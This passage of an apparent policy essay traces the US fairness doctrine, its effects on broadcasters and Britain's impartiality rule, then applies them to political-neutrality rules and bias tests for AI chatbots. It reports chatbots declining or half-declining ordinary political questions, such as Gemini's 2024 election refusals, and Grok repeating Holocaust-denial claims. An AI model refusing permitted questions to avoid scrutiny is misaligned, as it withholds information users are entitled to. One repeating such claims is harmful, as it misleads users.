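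By counting seconds, officials avoided judging the journalism, but they missed Abate's point. An engineer who researched accidents had argued for helmets, while an unnamed rider had argued against them.

More elaborate counting did not work either. The American Security Council Education Foundation transcribed a year of CBS Evening News reports on defence and foreign policy and sorted every sentence by whether it treated the threat to the United States as greater than the government thought, about the same, or smaller. It classed 3.54% of the sentences as "greater" and 61.83% as "smaller". In *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's refusal to treat this as evidence of imbalance. "National security" covered arms treaties, the Vietnam War, amnesty for draft evaders and the president's trip to China, and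 a view on one of these does not answer a view on another. Anyone who labels a chatbot's answers by political leaning and counts them will face the same objection.

### What the complaint figures show

In fiscal 1973, according to the D.C. Circuit, the FCC received about 2,400 complaints and asked for a reply to 94 of them, or 4%. For fiscal 1980, Rowan reports 10,301 fairness matters, 28 requests for a reply and six findings against stations. In 1981 stations lost three cases, all of them about failing to identify a sponsor properly, so none lost over imbalance alone.

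Rowan warns that 80 to 90% of the "complaints" the FCC counted were telephone calls. In an election year it received only 1,000 to 2,000 letters. Six findings out of 10,301 matters is about one in 1,700. Measured against the letters alone, the rate is between one in 170 and one in 330, which is still low. If the FCC counted differently in 1973, the fall in requests for a reply from 4% to 0.3% may not mean that it became stricter with complainants.

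Defenders of the doctrine cited the low numbers as evidence that it was a light burden, since few stations ever had to answer a complaint. Opponents said that most of the burden did not show up in those numbers. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), which came out against the doctrine, describes a complaint about coverage of a bond issue for an international exposition by KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington. The station won, but the case lasted more than 20 months and cost at least $20,000 in legal fees. Spokane's three television stations had a combined profit of about $494,000 in 1972, so the fees came to roughly an eighth of an average station's annual profit. The manager, news staff and two senior executives also spent 481 hours on the case.

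Some of the doctrine's defenders agreed that it worked mainly outside the FCC. Andrew Jay Schwartzman ran the Media Access Project, a law firm that helped groups get airtime. He said in 1982 that 90 to 95% of the serious inquiries it received ended without going to the FCC, and that a lack of formal cases was a sign of success. He considered this persuasion, but some broadcasters told Rowan's researchers it was close to extortion.

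Whether the public gained depends on how stations responded to demands for balance, and some did air the other side. In 1980, the San Francisco station KKHI ran 135 ads for a ballot measure to repeal rent control and apparently aired nothing against it until the FCC intervened. The station then gave the measure's opponents 42 free spots before the vote.

Other stations avoided the problem by refusing the original ads. When the drinks industry began advertising against a proposed bottle deposit in California, the measure's supporters wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They asked for free time at a ratio of two to one, which Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, take to mean twice as much as the industry bought. On those terms, a station would be paid for only one in three of the slots it gave to the two sides. The letter also suggested that stations could avoid the issue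 by not selling the industry any time, and fewer than a third of them sold it any.

This account is better evidence than a broadcaster's complaint about regulation because it comes from the Public Media Center, which helped groups use the doctrine and presented the California campaign as a success. Most of the state's stations stopped airing the original view under a rule meant to add an opposing one.

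### Red Lion and the party behind the complaint

On November 25, 1964, WGCB, a small religious station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, played a 15-minute tape by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. The airtime cost $7.50. Hargis spent less than two minutes of the tape attacking Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican who had just lost the presidential election. He called Cook a "professional mudslinger" and accused him of falsifying stories.

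Cook wrote to about 200 stations asking for free time to reply, and fewer than fifty offered it. WGCB's owner, the Reverend John Norris, sent him a price list. Cook then complained to the FCC, and WGCB offered him free time if he would say that he could not afford to pay. The FCC ruled that he did not have to say so. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine and the personal attack rule. It considered the fear that they would silence stations speculative.

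The justices did not know how Cook's complaint had come about. Friendly (1976), a former president of CBS News, traced it to the White House in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*. He found that in October 1963 an aide to President Kennedy had asked a publicist named Wayne Phillips whether the doctrine could be used to support the president's programmes. Supporters of the nuclear test-ban treaty had just used it to demand airtime to reply to hostile radio preachers.

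Phillips moved to the Democratic National Committee, which paid for a listening post to record right-wing broadcasts and produced a kit on how to demand airtime. Before Cook's book on Goldwater was published, the committee also promised to buy 50,000 copies. By the end of the 1964 campaign, the committee's lawyer counted 1,678 hours of free airtime obtained through 1,035 letters to stations. Bill Ruder, whose public relations firm worked on the campaign, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided that continuing was too expensive. When Hargis attacked Cook, the committee helped Cook demand airtime to reply.

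Parts of this are disputed. The editor of *The Nation* denied that the party had suggested Cook's magazine article on right-wing radio, but Friendly stood by his account. The campaign's effects are also less well documented than its aims. Its lawyer wrote only that the letters "may have inhibited" stations, though he had every reason to claim success. Hazlett and Sosa go further, saying that most stations carrying Hargis dropped him.

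Those 1,678 hours may also show that the doctrine worked as intended. WGCB broadcast eleven hard-line conservative programmes on the day of the Hargis attack, and without the doctrine its listeners would not have heard Cook's side from the station. But people could send the same letter to answer a programme or to get rid of it, and the FCC had no way to tell which they wanted.

Republicans used the doctrine too. After CBS gave the Democrats time to answer President Nixon's speeches on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee demanded time to answer the Democrats. The FCC agreed, but a federal appeals court overturned its decision. Hazlett and Sosa also describe a White House campaign that used threats of fairness complaints to influence the networks' coverage. As part of that campaign, Nixon's aide Charles Colson called the head of CBS or its president about once a month for two and a half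 years.

### The FCC turns against its own rule

In 1974 the FCC said it had seen no credible evidence that the fairness doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues, but in 1985 it concluded that this effect was widespread.

Its main argument was that the doctrine gave stations an incentive to air only the minimum on controversial issues, because that was the easiest way to comply. A station could satisfy the coverage duty with very little, and the FCC presumed that it had. In the doctrine's whole history, the agency enforced that duty against only one station, which had neglected strip mining in a mining state. But the balance duty applied whenever a station aired a controversial issue, even one it could have ignored.

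The FCC collected examples of material that stations had chosen not to air. One station dropped a series on religious cults because of what a complaint might cost. Another turned down a paid programme on the nuclear arms race. A Houston station invited a former city official to discuss police pay, but would not air his views on firefighters' pay because that might have raised another issue it had to balance. In an industry survey, only 45% of the stations that responded had broadcast an editorial in the previous two years.

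Defenders of the doctrine replied that these were self-serving stories from companies that wanted less regulation. They also argued that in some cases a station's ordinary news coverage would probably have provided enough balance. Both objections have some force. The survey does not show how many stations would have broadcast editorials without the doctrine, and a manager who dislikes controversy can blame a federal rule. The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, had also already argued in print for leaving broadcasting to the market, so the agency was not a neutral judge.

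Testimony from groups that wanted to keep the doctrine is harder to dismiss. The National Rifle Association and a trade association for glass packaging both said that stations had refused their ads on ballot measures to avoid giving free time to the other side. Mobil, another supporter, said that broadcasters had refused its ads while newspapers accepted them. Mobil did not blame the doctrine for this, but the FCC did.

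The FCC considered enforcing the coverage duty more strictly but decided against it, because officials would then decide which issues stations had to discuss. It also left repeal to Congress, because it was unclear whether a 1959 amendment had already written the doctrine into law. A court ruled in 1986 that the amendment had not. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. That August the FCC abolished the doctrine while deciding a complaint against a television station in Syracuse, New York.

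Repeal drew opposition from both liberals and conservatives. In *The Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine and the Irony of Talk Radio*, Clogston (2016) counted 114 letters in the FCC's file for the doctrine and 29 for repeal. According to Hazlett and Sosa, those who protested in 1987 included the American Civil Liberties Union, Mobil, the NAACP and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan.

### What happened to radio after repeal

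If the doctrine had been suppressing controversial programmes, their number should have risen after it ended. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) tested this with radio in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* They describe the doctrine as a tax on controversial speech, because a station that aired such speech might have to give opponents free airtime.

They used an industry yearbook that lists each format a station broadcasts for more than 20 hours a week. They grouped the formats into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religious, foreign-language and mixed, and tracked each group's share from 1975 to 1995. The figures below are from their 1998 article.

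| | AM | FM |
|---|---|---|
| Information formats, 1975 | 4.29% | 4.64% |
| Information formats, 1995 | 27.60% | 7.39% |
| Music formats, 1975 | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Music formats, 1995 | 51.7% | 79.6% |
| Growth in number of stations, 1975–1995 | 11.1% | 102% |

Information formats gained most of their share of AM radio after the fairness doctrine's repeal in 1987. Their share rose by only about 2.4 percentage points in the twelve years before repeal, to about 6.7%, and then by 20.89 points between 1987 and 1995. Hazlett and Sosa found that the change in AM after 1987 was statistically significant. They did not run the same analysis on FM because the way FM formats were reported had changed during the period.

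The timing of the growth in talk counts against a rival explanation, the deregulation of 1981, when the FCC dropped its guideline that AM stations devote 8% of their time, and FM stations 6%, to non-entertainment programming. If that change had set off the growth, talk should have started growing well before 1987. Hazlett and Sosa also found that the 1981 reforms had little effect.

The move of music to FM is a stronger rival explanation. FM sounds better, which matters more for music than for talk. Its audience overtook AM's in 1979, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Hazlett and Sosa accept this and argue that repeal freed AM to use its advantage in talk.

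Their figures suggest that AM's decline caused much of the growth in information programming. Repeal freed FM stations too, but information formats gained less than three percentage points on FM in 20 years. On AM, music lost 39 points and information gained 23. The other 16 went to religious, foreign-language and mixed formats, and the doctrine had given stations much less reason to avoid a Spanish-language music show than a political one. However, AM lost its lead to FM eight years before talk radio began growing quickly, so the move to FM does not explain the timing by itself.

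Cheap national programming might explain the growth of talk radio after repeal. Satellites let one host reach hundreds of stations that could not afford a good local host, and Rush Limbaugh's show went national in August 1988, a year after repeal. Yearly counts of formats cannot separate the effects of repeal and national programming because the two came so close together. The two causes may also have depended on each other, because under the doctrine a station that carried three hours of Limbaugh a day would have had to air opposing views.

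Repeal probably contributed to the growth of talk on AM, but the study cannot show how much of the 21 points it accounts for. The study also measures only the amount of talk, so a station with a careful newsroom and a station with one angry host all day both count as information. The doctrine was supposed to give listeners contrasting views, and a format count cannot show whether they heard more or fewer of them after repeal. The figures offer some reassurance to someone who cares mainly about the volume of debate, but little to someone who worries about one-sided stations.

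### Where the doctrine helped

The best example for defenders of the fairness doctrine is WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. When James Meredith tried to enrol as the first Black student at the University of Mississippi, WLBT's general manager urged white viewers on air to rally at the campus and keep him out. The station interrupted network news about civil rights and refused local programmes on integration. Rowan quotes Friendly as finding no record of WLBT inviting any Black person to discuss a controversial issue during the civil rights struggle.

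The United Church of Christ and others challenged WLBT's licence in 1964. The FCC gave the station another year, and a court said that it should not have. The FCC still let WLBT keep its licence, and in 1969 the court ordered the agency to take it away. The case shows why people wanted the fairness doctrine, but it is poor evidence that the FCC could be trusted to apply it, because the viewers had to sue the agency to win.

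In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a conservative religious station in Media, Pennsylvania, partly because of the fairness doctrine. WXUR had broadcast antisemitic callers and a host who agreed with them. A station that played only music would have run less risk of losing its licence under the doctrine, although WXUR had aired far more argument than most stations, including opposing views. The FCC found that opponents had to speak in a hostile setting.

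The fairness doctrine's clearest public benefit came from its application to cigarette ads. In 1967, after a complaint by the lawyer John Banzhaf, the FCC ruled that stations running these ads also had to give significant time to the case against smoking. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968). Viewers then saw health warnings that no advertiser would have paid for, until Congress banned cigarette ads from the air in 1971.

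It was hard to decide which ads the doctrine should cover. In a letter that Friendly quotes, Norris had asked Cook whether Ford could claim free airtime to reply when a General Motors ad called its cars the best. The environmental group Friends of the Earth did campaign for replies to luxury car ads, and others invoked the doctrine against ads for snowmobiles, trash compactors and Crest toothpaste, as Hazlett and Sosa recount. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying it to ordinary product ads. Banzhaf had got a second side on the air, but an anti-smoking group in Miami later kept one side off some stations. The group wrote to local stations before a vote on a smoking measure, and ten of them refused to sell time to the tobacco industry's campaign.

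### Britain's due impartiality rule

Britain kept its version of the fairness doctrine. The Communications Act 2003 requires broadcasters to show due impartiality in news and in coverage of political controversy and current public policy. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, so a broadcaster does not have to give every view equal time.

The regulator, Ofcom, enforces the rule with fines. In 2019 it fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 over seven programmes, most of them about Syria or the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. In October 2024 it fined GB News £100,000 for a programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from an audience. Ofcom found that he had been able to promote his policies in an election year with too little challenge. The High Court overturned two other findings against GB News in February 2025, about programmes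 presented by the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg. The judge held that Ofcom had applied rules for news programmes to current affairs programmes.

The British system fixes one of the American doctrine's worst faults, which was that viewers had to build the case themselves. Ofcom can obtain the recording from the broadcaster and investigate. It also punishes more than the FCC usually did, so broadcasters have at least as much reason for caution. But Britain's publicly funded BBC must cover the news whatever the legal risk, so the amount of political coverage on British television is weak evidence of how the rule would affect a commercial company that could drop the subject.

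### Terms for a balance duty on AI answers

If a law required contrasting views in every answer about a controversial issue, the easiest way for a commercial AI provider to comply would be to decline such questions, as Google's Gemini did with many election queries in 2024. A balance duty therefore needs a limit on refusals. The FCC never enforced its coverage duty seriously, partly because that meant telling stations which issues mattered. Chatbot users choose the issues themselves, so a tester can ask 1,000 questions about local ballot measures and count how many the model declines, without deciding which deserve attention.

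Giving the other side also costs a provider less than it cost a station. KKHI's 42 free spots used up airtime the station could have sold, whereas a chatbot asked about rent control can add the case against it in a few sentences. That removes most of the burden *Cullman* created, but a drafter still has to decide which views the duty should cover. It should apply to disputes about policy and values but not to settled facts, such as whether smoking causes cancer, where accuracy matters more than balance.

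The law should apply the balance test to individual answers. A station could air the case for rent control on Monday and the case against it on Thursday, and a regular listener had a fair chance of hearing both. A provider that gave one user the case for and another user the case against would be balanced overall, but each user would have seen only one side.

Individual users are in a worse position than Abate was, because they cannot see what the model tells anyone else. Enforcement should therefore rely on tests by a regulator or an independent auditor with access to the system, as Ofcom has access to recordings. Users could still report bad answers to help testers decide where to look, but a report alone should not oblige the provider to defend or change the answer. The Democrats' letters and the California bottle campaign worked because each demand could cost a station money whether or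 not it had merit. Sending 1,035 letters in 1964 took a staff and a listening post, whereas an AI system could write that many complaints in an afternoon.

The personal attack rule would be easier to adapt than the general duty, because it concerns a specific accusation against one person. A provider cannot notify everyone its model criticizes, since it does not read the answers. But the provider could let people who find a serious accusation against them submit a short reply, and have the model include that reply whenever it repeats the accusation. If the accusation is false, the provider should remove it, because adding a reply would still show the false claim to every user who asks.

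## Deciding whether to require political neutrality of AI

The American rule closest to a fairness doctrine for AI applies only to models the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, limits agencies to language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

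Unlike the fairness doctrine, the order does not require opposing views, so a model that avoided politics could comply. The order's only example of a dogma is DEI, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. If a health agency asks a model to summarize research on whether hospitals treat Black patients differently, an accurate summary may well use both terms. The vendor cannot tell from the order whether such a summary would count as truth-seeking or dogma.

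Under the narrower sentence about developers, they may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. It does not cover unintended slant, and it allows deliberate slant if the vendor discloses it, for instance by revealing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question). This is closer to the rule that stations must name an ad's sponsor than to the fairness doctrine. It is also easier to enforce, since an official can check whether a vendor disclosed its instructions without deciding whether an answer about immigration was fair.

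### What vendors have to show

That December, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He told agencies to request four things from every vendor: its acceptable use policy; a model card or similar summary of training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

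An agency may ask for more if the planned use requires it, as a public chatbot might. It can request system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid demanding the model's weights. Contracts must allow the agency to terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

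A vendor can supply all four basic items without testing its model for political slant. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that vendors evaluate themselves and that the guidance sets no minimum level of detail. She also objected that users' reports go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations, but it does not require one for members of the public.

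Her criticism of enforcement is more serious. Civil society groups, including her own, had told the budget office that xAI's Grok repeated Holocaust-denial talking points and claims that South Africa was committing "white genocide". She wrote that the government was still expanding its use of Grok as of March 2026. Both parties used the fairness doctrine against their critics, and a neutrality rule would have the same fault if officials enforced it only against slants they dislike.

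### How the contract wording shrank in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft let the government test a model, suspend its use until officials were satisfied, and charge the contractor for removing it, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A revised draft required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

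Many contractors sell access to models that other companies make. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported a trade coalition's objection that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The objection is reasonable, because a reseller can decline to offer a model but usually cannot retrain it. The privacy group EPIC and its partners argued that, without a definition of neutrality, an administration could use the threat of a lost contract to make developers change their models for political reasons.

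The final clause took effect on October 19. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA cut most of the references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The government can still check models for "unsolicited ideological content". "Unsolicited" is a useful limit because it should protect a model that writes a partisan speech when a user asks for one. But a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant.

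The Pentagon issued its own templates a day later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the contract language to the purchase. Two offices could therefore hold the same model to different standards.

State officials have tried consumer protection law instead. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group asked several chatbots to rank recent presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had declined to rank the presidents. These replies are not enough to show a political slant, because there were very few of them and the chatbots were asked for an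 opinion, which has no correct answer to compare the replies with.

### Matched questions from opposite sides

One common way to test an AI model for political bias is to make the same request from two opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it, and compare the answers. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* from Stephen's Lighthouse. An AI model graded the answers because people would have taken far too long.

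eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the scores for even-handedness: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and its own model did the grading, which is a reason for caution, but its models did not come first.

The test also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and those rates were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, at 46%, and Sonnet 4.5's was 28%. A model can therefore help both sides equally well while most of its answers present only one side. That is fine when the user asked for a persuasive essay, but it matters more when someone asks whether rent control works.

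OpenAI took a different approach in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. A grading model then looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
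- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and it was greatest on charged liberal questions. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so every model would fail a legal requirement to score zero.

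OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure understates how common bias is in political responses, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. At a billion responses a day, 0.01% would be 100,000 responses.

### Asking users, and comparing models with parties

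A company that tests its own model also decides what counts as fair. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which Andrew Hall and two co-authors instead had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Users overwhelmingly thought some of the most popular models leaned left, and Republicans and Democrats often agreed. The researchers also found that a small change in the instructions made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted.

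Agreement among raters from different parties is good evidence that people notice a slant, but it cannot show whether an answer is accurate. If the evidence on tariffs or vaccines favours one party's position, a truthful answer will look partisan to the other party's supporters. A vendor that changed the answer to improve its ratings would make it less truthful in order to have it rated more neutral, although the federal order requires both neutrality and truth-seeking. Raters also cannot easily notice when an answer leaves out an argument.

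Researchers can compare a model's answers with party positions instead of relying on impressions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. It found that, apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed much in response to the political shift in Washington. But a quiz usually makes a model choose an answer, so it may not show how the model explains an issue to someone who wants to understand it.

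The Dutch data protection authority tested something closer to what voters do. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters who matched particular parties, and compared the chatbots' advice with that of established online voting guides. In 56% of cases the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. They almost never put some other parties first, even when the voter's views matched one of those parties exactly.

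A left-right score could have missed this completely, because errors towards the two ends of the spectrum cancel out. The Dutch test also had a reasonably clear right answer, which most political questions lack. A drafter could use it as a model for a narrow duty on voting advice, but it is weak evidence of how fairly the same chatbots would explain a dispute over asylum policy.

### How much the test conditions change the result

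The most widely discussed figures of 2026 came from The Washington Post. According to its report, reprinted in Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*, the model behind ChatGPT gave exclusively right-leaning arguments just once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

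The newspaper had told the models to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed these restrictions in stages. It then dropped questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, on which fewer than 30% of either party's voters supported the answer assigned to their side.

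| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, repeated | close to the Post's 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words barely leave room for one argument, so the last two rows are a better guide to ordinary use. Under stricter scoring on the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Checking whether both sides appear is a poor test, because an answer can mention the conservative case in one sentence and then dismiss it. The post's author is openly critical of Trump and used AI models as graders, but the models' labels matched the newspaper's own on 178 of 180 answers.

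Instructions with no political content more than doubled GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers, from 34% to about 80%. The size of that change is more useful to a drafter than any single figure, because deployers routinely write such instructions. If the pharmacy chain told its chatbot to answer everything in 30 words, a customer who asked about drug pricing laws might get only one side of the argument, even though the model had passed the provider's own tests. A neutrality rule would have to specify the test conditions and hold deployers responsible for slant that their own instructions cause.

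### What a tester can do that a viewer could not

Abate and the Wilderness Society could have recorded the broadcasts they complained about, but a chatbot's answers are private and vary from one attempt to the next. A screenshot of a biased reply therefore shows that the model can produce it, but not how often it does.

On the other hand, a tester can give a chatbot the same task a thousand times with the politics reversed in an afternoon, which nobody could have done with CBS and its motorcycle report. A large sample makes it easier to tell bias from chance. Suppose a model refuses 5% of conservative requests and 9% of matching liberal ones. With 30 requests on each side, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the typical size of a chance error) is about 6.6 percentage points, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 on each side, the standard error falls to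 about 1.1 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Anthropic's even-handedness score, like the fairness doctrine, gives credit for overall balance, so a regulator would also need to know how often the model presents opposing views. Even then, laboratory tests usually pose questions as a user with no history. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that models can adapt their answers to the user, which may reinforce the user's existing beliefs. Testers could look for this by repeating the questions with invented user histories, some conservative and some liberal.

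### Refusing the subject

A provider can avoid accusations of slant by not answering, as Google's Gemini did with many election questions in 2024. Some evidence suggests that companies have refused to answer for this reason. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) notes that OpenAI tried to reduce biased answers by stopping its models from responding to questions likely to produce them. Brookings found that most chatbots had guardrails against political answers, but users could easily get around them, except on Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

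More general tests suggest that outright refusal was uncommon by late 2025. In Anthropic's test, the Claude models refused 3 to 5% of requests, Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. OpenAI also found political refusals rare. Neither finding covers election questions specifically, and a company's motive can't be inferred from its refusal rate. Regulators also create some of the pressure to refuse. The Dutch authority responded to its results by urging providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

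A test that looks only for differences between the two sides can easily miss refusals, because a model that declined all 1,350 of Anthropic's pairs would treat left and right identically. Half-refusals, which sound helpful but don't do what the user asked, are harder to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5, acting as the grader, sometimes passed pairs where one answer was a half-refusal.

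So a test should report refusals separately and count any answer that does not do the task as a refusal. It should also include similar questions without the politics. If a model will explain how a school board election works but not what the candidates have said about school funding, the comparison shows that it is avoiding the politics rather than the subject. A rule could then allow a chatbot to decline to recommend a candidate while requiring it to report candidates' public positions.

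### Whether competition is enough

The argument for requiring neutrality is that a few companies may shape what very many people read about politics. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that users may not notice a subtle slant, and that European law addresses it mostly through rules aimed at other harms. A biased newspaper competes with others on the same newsstand, but someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure may never compare its answer with another source.

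Zhang argues that competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and other sources, can deal with much of the problem. Zhang thinks bans and licensing would weaken that competition, while well-designed transparency rules and audits would help it. The Washington Post's figures give the argument about competition some support. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same 30-word limit that made GPT-5.5 look so one-sided, so a user who wants balance can switch chatbots.

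The same test also shows a weakness in relying on choice. The social media company Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder. Although the test set a tight word limit, the result still shows that customers cannot judge a model's politics from its advertising. Models trained on similar text may share a slant regardless of what their makers intend.

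This supports disclosure more than compulsory neutrality. Kuenzler and Schmid, who take the danger more seriously than Zhang does, also want more competition. A legislature could require the largest providers to publish their results on a common set of matched questions, with separate figures for even-handedness, opposing views and refusals. It could also let an outside auditor repeat the test with new questions. The legislature would not need to set a pass mark. Setting one would require officials to decide how much conservatism or liberalism is correct, and would raise its own free speech problems.

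A government buying a model for its own staff has a better claim to set a pass mark for political neutrality, since any customer may specify what it wants. It should name the test in the contract before the vendor bids. Otherwise, a vendor that loses its contract over "unsolicited ideological content" cannot show whether its model failed a test or an official disliked the model's answers.

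## Choosing when to check: before release, during use or after complaint

A vendor can run any test specified in its contract before delivering a model, but the model then answers questions for months. A screening rule therefore has to specify both what a company must check for and when. Broadcasters checked scripts and tapes in advance, listened to live programmes as they aired, and handled complaints afterwards. In 1971 the FCC told radio stations that any of these methods was acceptable for song lyrics, but many stations still reacted as if it had banned the songs.

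### How networks and stations checked ads

In the mid-1980s NBC's clearance department reviewed about 50,000 scripts, storyboards and finished ads a year. Its editors compared each one with the network's code and asked advertisers to prove their factual claims. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Networks' role in keeping rein on ads*, NBC sent 8 to 9% back for major revision. In 1985 it asked for more evidence on another 14% and rejected only 0.2%, or about 100 ads, outright.

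The rejection rate understates how much the networks kept off the air. All three refused ads for contraceptives, even while the surgeon general was pressing them to carry condom ads because of AIDS. A manufacturer that knows about such a ban has little reason to submit an ad. The networks mainly feared offending viewers, but under the fairness doctrine a condom ad might also have obliged them to give opponents airtime.

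Local stations did much less checking. Wicks (1989), in *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter*, surveyed 476 commercial television stations after the FCC had relaxed its rules on deceptive ads. At most of them, the sales manager, whose job was to sell airtime, decided whether to accept an ad. The average time spent on this work was about five hours a week, but the most common answer was one hour. Only 43% of stations had a policy of asking for proof of claims. More had policies on particular types of ad, such as those about public issues (79%) and contraceptives (78%).

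About 84% of the managers had seen an ad they turned down appear on another station in the same market. A station that refused a misleading ad lost the revenue, and local viewers often saw the ad anyway. Stations therefore did poorly on Kraakman's third condition, that a gatekeeper can reliably stop the misconduct.

### Britain's shared checking service

British commercial broadcasters avoid that problem by sharing a checker. Their licences require ads not to mislead, harm or offend, and ITV, Sky and Channel 4 fund Clearcast to check ads for them, according to its *Who We Are*. An agency first submits a script with evidence for every claim. Clearcast does not accept press releases or web links as evidence. Once Clearcast approves the script, the agency films the ad, usually sends a rough cut, and then submits the finished version. Staff watch new submissions together each morning.

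Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance* tells agencies to allow two to three weeks for clearance. Clearcast says agencies can pay £1,320 plus tax for a decision on the final version within two hours if it has already approved the rough cut. If there is no time for the full process, Clearcast may give provisional clearance, which it can later withdraw.

Clearcast's review of the year, *2024*, lists 26,041 scripts, 48,562 filmed ads and more than 30,000 final approvals. It gives no rejection rate, and one can't be calculated from the gap between filmed ads and approvals, because the same ad can count once as a rough cut and again as a finished film. For 2025, Clearcast's *About Clearance & Regulation* lists about the same number of scripts but more than 103,000 filmed ads, so Clearcast may not have counted the same things in both years.

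Britain's ad regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), later ruled against 13 of the ads that Clearcast approved in 2024. Clearcast may have made more mistakes than that, because the ASA investigates after people complain. In 2025, the ASA ruled against 15 television ads. Its *Consistency with Clearance Centres* reports that the ASA disagreed with Clearcast most often about whether an ad was misleading, rather than about evidence, harm or offence. Even a trained reviewer with supporting evidence and several days to think can misjudge how an audience will understand an ad.

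### Live programmes and the delay button

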